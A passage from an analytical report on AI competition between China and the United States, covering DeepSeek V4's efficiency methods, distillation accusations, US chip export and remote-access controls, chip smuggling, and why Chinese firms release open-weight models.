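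V4 cuts the work in two ways. Some layers merge the entries of neighbouring tokens, then use a quick scoring step to select the merged entries most relevant to the current token. If each merged entry covered four tokens, a million entries would shrink to 250,000, and the model would process only a small selection of those in detail. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry, then compare the current token with all the merged entries. The model also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged to preserve nearby detail.

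With a million tokens in context, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needed. The saving is smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the computation. The smaller cache is especially useful in China because the cache normally sits in high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. A chip that uses less memory for each conversation can serve more customers at once.

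Developers also save memory by storing numbers less precisely. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, but V4 uses only four for each weight in its routed experts. Four bits can represent at most 16 values. The common four-bit format allows 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, so a weight of 2.4 becomes 2. Groups of weights share a scale factor that stretches the range to fit them. DeepSeek applies this rounding during the later stages of training so that the model learns to work with the coarser numbers. At four bits each, 1.6 trillion weights would take up 0.8 terabytes instead of 3.2. Current chips multiply four-bit numbers by eight-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers, so for now the format only saves memory.

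American developers can use all these techniques too. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for instance, are mixtures of experts with four-bit weights. Efficient design explains how a company with few chips can build a strong model, but not why companies with more chips and access to the same methods are only months ahead.

### What DeepSeek's training costs leave out

In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run, including fine-tuning. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later published for R1 covers only the extra reasoning training on top of V3. Neither figure can therefore be meaningfully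 compared with an American company's annual budget.

The V4 report contains enough detail for a rough estimate of the newer model's computation. Pretraining, the first stage of training, takes about six operations per active weight per token: two to process the token and four to work out the corrections to the weights. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

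A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish the training run in four weeks if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. China has about two million H100-equivalents, far more than a successful run on this scale needs. The shortage matters more for the experiments before the run and for serving customers afterwards, as DeepSeek's five-hour outage in October 2026 may illustrate.

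American training runs may not be vastly larger than Chinese ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Those runs were less than about ten times the size of V4 Pro's pretraining.

### Distillation and the accusations

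Distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. DeepSeek also used it to build V4. It first trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then trained a single student to match all of them. The student writes an answer, and at each step the training compares its probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

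$$\sum_{v} p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token. If the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 90 per cent and a wrong one 10 per cent, while the student is split evenly, the sum is about 0.51. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A company can do this only with models it controls. Someone who distils a rival's closed model through an API mostly gets finished text, without the full probabilities and often without the model's original reasoning. The text alone is still very useful. At Fable 5.2's current prices, 13 million exchanges, each with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would cost about $1.1 million, far less than developing such a model. That is the main reason developers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also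 says that copies made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Neither gave numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

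| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would partly substitute for the original reasoning, which is hidden. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

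Outsiders cannot check the account records behind these claims. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it used the accusation to argue for chip controls it already supported. Still, Anthropic describes specific evidence, including request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same activity on their own platforms.

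DeepSeek answered the earlier charge in the peer-review documents that accompanied its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. This reply is plausible, but it predates Anthropic's accusation and does not address the alleged use of Claude.

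### How much distillation explains

DeepSeek's own experiments show how well distillation works. The company distilled R1 into small models using about 800,000 examples. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics contest after this training, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same base model by large-scale trial and error. R1 scored 79.8 per cent.

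The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of what it used on the small models. MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times that small-model total, enough to shape a model's coding skills considerably. Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is therefore more plausible for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, though a small set of well-chosen examples can be more useful than a large set chosen carelessly.

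Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks that constant distillation probably accounts for much of the open models' ability to keep pace, but that it matters less than it did because of the rise of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so the model depends less on another model's answers. However, this method needs tasks and a way to grade the results, and a rival's model can supply both. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this purpose.

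Distillation cannot explain the efficiency of the Chinese models. Claude's answers don't reveal how its attention works or how Anthropic arranges its chips, so DeepSeek could not have copied V4's design from them. Measurements since February show no consistent change in the gap between American and Chinese models. If the gap had clearly widened after American developers tried to block the accounts used for distillation, my reading of the evidence would be wrong.

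### Do better algorithms help followers or leaders?

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years. This includes better designs, data and training methods, and anything else that gets the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year.

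The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls sixfold each year, which helps followers as long as they learn the new methods. A developer that reaches the same level $t$ years after the leader needs only $6^{-t}$ of the leader's compute, or 64 per cent after three months and 30 per cent after eight. To manage with a seventh of the compute, it would have to wait 13 months, which is longer than any recent estimate of the gap. More efficient methods therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Either the leading Chinese developers have more than a seventh of their rivals' compute, which renting makes quite possible, or they use it better, or distillation makes up the difference.

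New methods spread quickly between laboratories. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting weights during training. Moonshot showed in 2025 that it worked on large models, and DeepSeek then adopted it for V4. Lambert considers the Chinese laboratories' habit of building openly on one another's work an advantage that American companies can do little to match.

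The leaders also have an advantage, because the best models now speed up the research that produces the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and staff interviews, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. METR cautions that its index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

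On the index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9-fold. A Chinese developer that had kept to the old pace for the past year would have made only about six months' worth of Anthropic's progress, and would now be nearly six months further behind. Most of the measured gaps have not grown nearly that much. Chinese developers may have sped up too, since they have capable coding models of their own. The effect may also not have shown up yet, because METR's figure includes models that nobody outside Anthropic could use, and it covers only one company.

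Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the leaders keep more of their methods secret, followers will have to run experiments to rediscover them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Once AI agents run most of the experiments, a laboratory's chips will limit both the number of agents and the number of experiments they can run, and the chip shortage will probably hold Chinese developers back more than it does now.

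## Have American chip controls slowed China or changed what it builds?

American export controls have very probably left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have bought. The evidence that the controls also turned China towards open-weight models is much weaker, and comes mainly from one study that distinguishes Chinese developers from American ones by the hour of the day. Chinese policy also favoured open source years before the first controls.

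### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. BIS said it wanted to limit China's advanced weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022).

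The 2022 rule applied to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. BIS closed this loophole on 17 October 2023 by replacing the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, a chip's processing performance relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The revision extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. It also covered exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, a phrase lawyers are now arguing about.

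In December 2024 BIS turned to the parts and tools China needs to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies, capped sales to many other countries and made refusal the default for the most sensitive ones. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*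 (2025). BIS did not formally withdraw the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### Which sales are allowed now

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

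The conditions for selling H200 chips to China are strict on paper. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a seller may ship China at most half as many chips as it ships to American customers for domestic use, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen its own customers. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

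Washington approved ten buyers for H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But importing the chips also requires Beijing's permission, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. In November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for that permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies have to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

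On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the previous quarter.

| What a Chinese company wants | American rule in early December 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in China | Licence needed | Washington has never approved a sale |
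| H200s or similar chips in China | Licence needed, case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| More than 12 million TPP of rented compute abroad | Supplier needs a licence, case by case | Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one |
| Less rented compute abroad | Generally no licence, unless Chinese companies use over half the data centre | Suppliers have to check who their customers are |
| Rented compute in the United States | Outside the new rule | Still possible |

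The Blackwell entry comes from The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, which also notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips.

### How the remote-access rule works

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, deals with the rented compute in the table. Before then, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia without breaking American law.

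A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The same limit covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS calculates TPP for each chip from the manufacturer's figures:

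$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-accumulates per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the factor of two counts them as separate operations. An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $2 \times 494.75 \times 16 = 15{,}832$. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, which gives the same result. The limit in H100s is then

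$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

A data centre passes the limit once it gives Chinese companies 758 H100s. For Nvidia's newer chips, the National Law Review (2026) puts the threshold at 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

The limit, equivalent to 757 H100s, is very low by the standards of frontier AI. At the rate assumed earlier, that many H100s would need about a year to pretrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tencent's lease from Oracle covers 100,000 chips, which is more than 130 times the limit even if each chip is only as powerful as an H100.

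Splitting chips between buildings does not help if the buildings work as one system, because BIS adds up compute across "linked" data centres. A company that only wants to answer customers' questions could perhaps rent many small, separate clusters, since each can run its own copy of a model. Training one large model that way is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If a Malaysian operator bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory above the limit, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. American operators abroad get no exemption, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, so the rule also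 covers Oracle's lease to Tencent.

Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

Compute used only for recommending products or content is exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier reports it, which matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a company could keep ranking videos on its rented chips but not train a language model on them.

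The rule also restricts two other routes. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have AI chips made at foreign factories.

The investment bank Jefferies expected the rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress answered that other customers were waiting for the chips, so the rules would not reduce total revenue. If she is right, the rules cost Nvidia little but could greatly harm Chinese renters. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington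 persists.

### The dispute over legal authority

American export law covers goods, software and technology. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company renting out computing power exports none of these, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over rented compute. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in its interim rule on remote access.

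BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. That is reasonable for new shipments, because a chip bound for a data centre in Malaysia is a physical export, and BIS has long required licences for goods based on how the buyer will use them. Its position is weaker where the operator already owns the chips and only the customer changes. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

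BIS also maintains that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of its compute, and it advises anyone who broke that requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable". BIS's guidance from May 2025 makes them harder to believe. It treated training models for Chinese companies in rented data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, which would have been an oddly narrow warning if much of that business was already illegal.

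### Smuggling and front companies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also insisted Nvidia had complied with export controls. He did not say how many chips were involved. Epoch AI's estimate is so wide that smuggled chips could supply either a small or a large share of China's compute.

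The senators asked mostly about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts its history, partly from New York Times reporting. Three weeks after the October 2023 rule, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singaporean company. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, it then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese.

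Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire suspects Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, of supplying them, because the controls do not stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

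A Chinese company could have used Megaspeed's chips without the chips entering China. If Megaspeed housed them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba, whether it broke the law may depend on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule. An estimate of smuggled chips can therefore leave out many of the chips Chinese companies use, and adding rented chips to smuggled ones can count the same chips twice.

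Chips sold under license may be diverted too. The New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS had cleared to buy H200s, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. New Matrix's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions.

### What happened to Chinese AI around the controls

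*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in what China builds. Jin and colleagues argue that models anyone can run and modify become more valuable when access to foreign chips and closed models becomes uncertain. If so, Chinese developers would turn to open AI software when Washington tightens its rules.

To test this, the researchers used GitHub, where programmers share code in projects called repositories. Programmers can fork a repository, which means copying it into their own account, to build on it. The researchers counted weekly forks in the five weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which supported American chipmaking, and the controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

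Compared with the week before each event, weekly forks rose by 143 per 1,000 language-model repositories in the China-associated group and by 12 per 1,000 in the American one. The difference was largest around the controls that directly restricted access to advanced compute. The researchers also compared language-model repositories with other repositories, to remove the effect of anything that raised all Chinese activity on GitHub equally.

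After the 2022 chip controls, the number of Chinese contributions to AI research grew relative to the American number on six topics that help when compute is scarce: compressing models, fine-tuning only a few weights, running models efficiently, training them efficiently, saving memory, and running AI on phones and other small devices. This comparison is based on a search of the titles and abstracts of AI papers.

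Chinese open models also spread beyond China. In research papers, Chinese and American scientists mentioned them at broadly similar rates. Among 35 American and 11 Chinese companies whose staff publish AI research, each country's firms mentioned models from both countries but slightly preferred their own. On GitHub, American and Chinese developers forked the main model repositories at similar rates just after release, but the American numbers levelled off sooner.

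Many of the improvements came from people other than the original developers. In a comparison of 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 derivatives, the best derivatives in every size class repeatedly matched or beat the official models, with the largest gains among small models.

American patents, by contrast, often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments keep the names of Chinese models out, so that patents understate how much American companies use them. They may be right, but the companies may instead use Chinese models less in products they patent. Patent applications also usually stay unpublished for 18 months, which would hide much of what inventors did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

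### Did the controls cause the openness?

The fork figures are weaker evidence than they look because the study inferred each developer's country from the time of the fork. It assigned forks made up to and including hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records events in Universal Time. If the study used those times unchanged, the "Chinese" period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing but also includes the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

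The Chinese period also lasts 18 hours, and the American one six. If forks arrived evenly around the clock and rose by the same percentage everywhere, the Chinese figure would rise three times as much as the American one. The reported rise is twelve times as large, so the unequal hours alone would not produce it. But forks do not arrive evenly, and no one can tell how much of the remainder is Chinese.

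The timing is also a problem because the week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday. Chinese developers would have forked more repositories when they returned to work the following week, even without the controls. The comparison with other kinds of software should remove part of that rebound, but the 0.143 figure doesn't include that adjustment.

New models also came out around the dates of the controls. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and a popular release draws developers to related tools as well as the model itself. The study cannot separate the effect of such releases from a reaction to the controls.

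Some of the growth in efficiency research would have happened even without the chip controls. The researchers counted contributions, not their share of each country's AI research. If Chinese contributions on model compression double from 100 to 200 while American ones grow from 100 to 150, the measure rises by 50, even if compression's share of AI research hasn't grown in either country. The same study shows that China's total AI research was growing faster than America's throughout the period.

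The Chinese government was promoting open innovation before the controls. Its Internet Plus strategy encouraged open, collaborative innovation in 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open source part of national digital strategy. The controls may have strengthened the case for open source by making self-reliance more urgent. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim causation.

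Even a clean result would not explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek decided to publish their own weights, because forking shows only that developers use open software, including American models such as Llama.

### How controls can slow China and make it more efficient

The case that controls limit China is simpler. American companies do not sell their best AI chips to Chinese buyers, and the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Chinese companies have rented chips across South-East Asia, and smugglers still find buyers for Nvidia servers. Some of the rented chips presumably serve customers outside China, but demand on this scale is hard to explain if Chinese companies have enough compute at home.

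The evidence on the other side is the efficient designs described earlier and the home market that Chinese chipmakers have largely taken over from Nvidia. Huang argued for years that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the H200 sales partly by arguing that they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

These effects can occur together. What a laboratory can do depends roughly on its effective compute:

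$$E = A \times C$$

where $C$ is the physical compute and $A$ is how much the developer gets out of each unit. Suppose controls cut a laboratory's compute to half of what it would have bought, and the shortage pushes its engineers to become 40 per cent more efficient than they would have been. Its effective compute is then $1.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, or 70 per cent of what it would have had. The controls have made it more efficient and slowed it down. Only a doubling of efficiency would have cancelled the loss.

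American laboratories can also use the efficiency methods that Chinese researchers publish. Chinese research can therefore make AI cheaper worldwide without bringing China closer to the frontier.

Losing access to Nvidia's chips hurts China immediately, but it also gives Huawei customers and income that may lead to better domestic chips years later. The December 2024 controls on memory and chipmaking tools are meant to prevent that later benefit. McGuire expects Congress to pass three more measures by the end of 2026, including the MATCH Act, which would strengthen the controls on tools and ban exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines China can still get.

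Beijing is now adding to the chip shortage, so American controls don't explain all of it. China has left 600,000 H200s in a warehouse in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so these chips would provide about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. Beijing is most likely accepting less compute today to secure customers for Chinese chips.

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to American chips. The capability gap does not show this, because a steady gap of a few months could mean that the controls achieved nothing or that they stopped China from catching up.

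Sudden changes that affect some companies more than others offer a better test, and one should come on 17 February 2027. Companies that rent a lot of compute abroad will need licensed suppliers by then, while those with most of their chips in China will be much less affected. If the controls limit companies' ability to train and serve models, the heavy renters should delay models, raise prices or ration use more than the others. If shortage makes companies more efficient, the heavy renters' next models should need less computation for the same quality. If it makes them more open, they should also begin to publish more of their weights. The comparison will fail if BIS grants most of the licences, or if Beijing allows H200 imports at the same time.

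## Why do Chinese companies release their models, and will they continue?

Chinese companies publish their models mainly because openness brings them users, staff and investors that they would struggle to attract with closed services. The Chinese government wants AI to spread through the economy and wants the country to rely less on foreign technology. Since 2025 the companies' and the government's goals have both favoured open release, but that is starting to change. Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed in November 2026, and the Commerce Ministry has drafted a rule that would require export licences for the largest models.

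### What the companies gain

A little-known start-up can advertise itself by releasing a strong model for free. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how popular open models help newcomers attract talent, capital and customers. One of its examples is MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's share price doubled on the first day.

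Moonshot has turned attention into sales. By June 2026 it had $300 million in annual recurring revenue, meaning a year of regular sales at the current rate, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. When it launched Kimi K3 in July, it promised to publish the weights but waited 11 days. Until then, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own app or API.

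DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave less commercial reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese news site 36Kr. He argued that keeping a model closed protects a lead only briefly, that a company's lasting advantage is its team, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. This attitude is probably easier to maintain at a company that grew out of a hedge fund than at one that needs sales to survive.

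Baidu changed its policy under pressure from competitors. In 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that closed models were more powerful and made more business sense. In February 2025, after R1's success, he told analysts that releasing the best models openly greatly helps adoption, and Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models that June. Once a rival gives away a model of similar quality, a company can't charge much for a closed one. Chinese customers are also less willing to pay for software, as Luong notes, so a Chinese developer gives up less income by publishing than an American one would.

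Alibaba can also earn money from open models by renting out the computers that run them. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but running them takes at least two servers full of top-end Nvidia or AMD chips, even in a compressed eight-bit format, so most users have to rent. The free version is also weaker than the one on Alibaba's cloud. According to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, it handles only text and about 262,000 tokens at a time, while the cloud version also accepts images, takes a million tokens and has built-in tools. The licence protects Alibaba from competing hosts, because a group that sells access to models and has had more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months needs Alibaba's permission to use Qwen3.8-Max commercially. Many earlier Qwen models had the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

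Chinese companies also release their models to attract foreign customers, because those who distrust Chinese servers can run an open model on other servers. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud. A Chinese company with a closed model can overcome that distrust only through quality or price.

### What the government wants

Chinese policy has encouraged open source for years without requiring it. The Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 encouraged companies to open up their software code, hardware designs and application services. The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry and public services, calls for support for open-source communities. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and in assessing teachers' work. Luong finds the same emphasis in the draft plan for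 2026 to 2030, and reports that the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI.

The Chinese government supports open models for several reasons. Factories and hospitals adopt AI faster when they can adapt a model without paying licence fees, and an open Chinese model makes them less reliant on American suppliers. Shared models also let laboratories with few chips avoid repeating one another's work. Luong does not settle whether China chose openness as a strategy or turned to it in response to the chip controls.

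Openness also helps Chinese diplomacy. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He then said AI must stay "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse. He did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* pointed out the tension between this message and the restrictions officials were already discussing.

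Until October 2026, companies made the final decision about releasing weights. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explained in July that regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could use it.

### Do open models and factories reinforce each other?

Luong argues that openness gives China an advantage that American chip controls can't easily remove. She describes two feedback loops, one in software and one in the physical economy.

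The software loop starts when a company publishes a model. Other developers adapt it, and the next generation of models incorporates the best of their ideas. ByteDance, for example, adapted a small Qwen model to describe videos, and in late 2025 its version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. The physical loop starts when factories, warehouses and robot makers use cheap open models. Their machines produce data that nobody could collect from the web. Developers use that data to build better models, which more factories then adopt.

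Small models connect the two loops. A camera system that checks products on an assembly line needs a small vision model trained on pictures from that line, which can run on modest chips. If most of AI's economic value comes from systems like this, controls on training huge models will miss that value.

DeepSeek adopted Muon after Moonshot had tested it on large models, which clearly shows that the software loop exists. The loop gives China only a limited advantage, however, because American developers can use the same published work.

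The physical loop is harder to establish because the data has to get from the factory back to a model developer, and publishing the weights makes that less likely. Alibaba receives every request that a manufacturer sends through its API, but nothing if the manufacturer runs Qwen on its own machines. Publishing the weights brings a developer more users, but it learns less from each of them.

One of Luong's examples is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras improved AI quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 per cent, and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. The factory would get these benefits from using AI even if it never shared its pictures. For the loop to work, a developer would have to obtain the pictures and use them to build a better model for other factories. The factory's competitors would then benefit from its data, so it has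 little reason to share the data for free.

Luong acknowledges much of this problem. China's data security law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has responded with a national register of public data, funding for open datasets and accounting rules that let companies record data as an asset. The accounting rules could discourage sharing, because a company that records its production data as an asset will probably want to be paid for it.

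The loop is most plausible inside companies that both build models and use them at scale. Alibaba can learn from its own online shops and ByteDance from its own video apps, without giving weights to foreigners. Some robot makers, including AgiBot and Fourier, have also published training data. If the physical loop does work, Beijing has a reason to spread models among Chinese factories, but the loop would work just as well if the best models never left the country.

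### From talks in July to a draft rule in October

China's Commerce Ministry spent about a month in early summer 2026 talking with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, which cites Reuters, the talks covered both open-weight and closed models. Participants also discussed treating the theft or leaking of proprietary AI as a national security crime and limiting who could invest in AI companies. Officials had not yet made any decisions.

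A panel of Chinese legal scholars, not the ministry, proposed the much-quoted tiered scheme. It would require a simple filing for basic tools and security reviews for stronger ones, and would ban foreign access to the most sensitive models.

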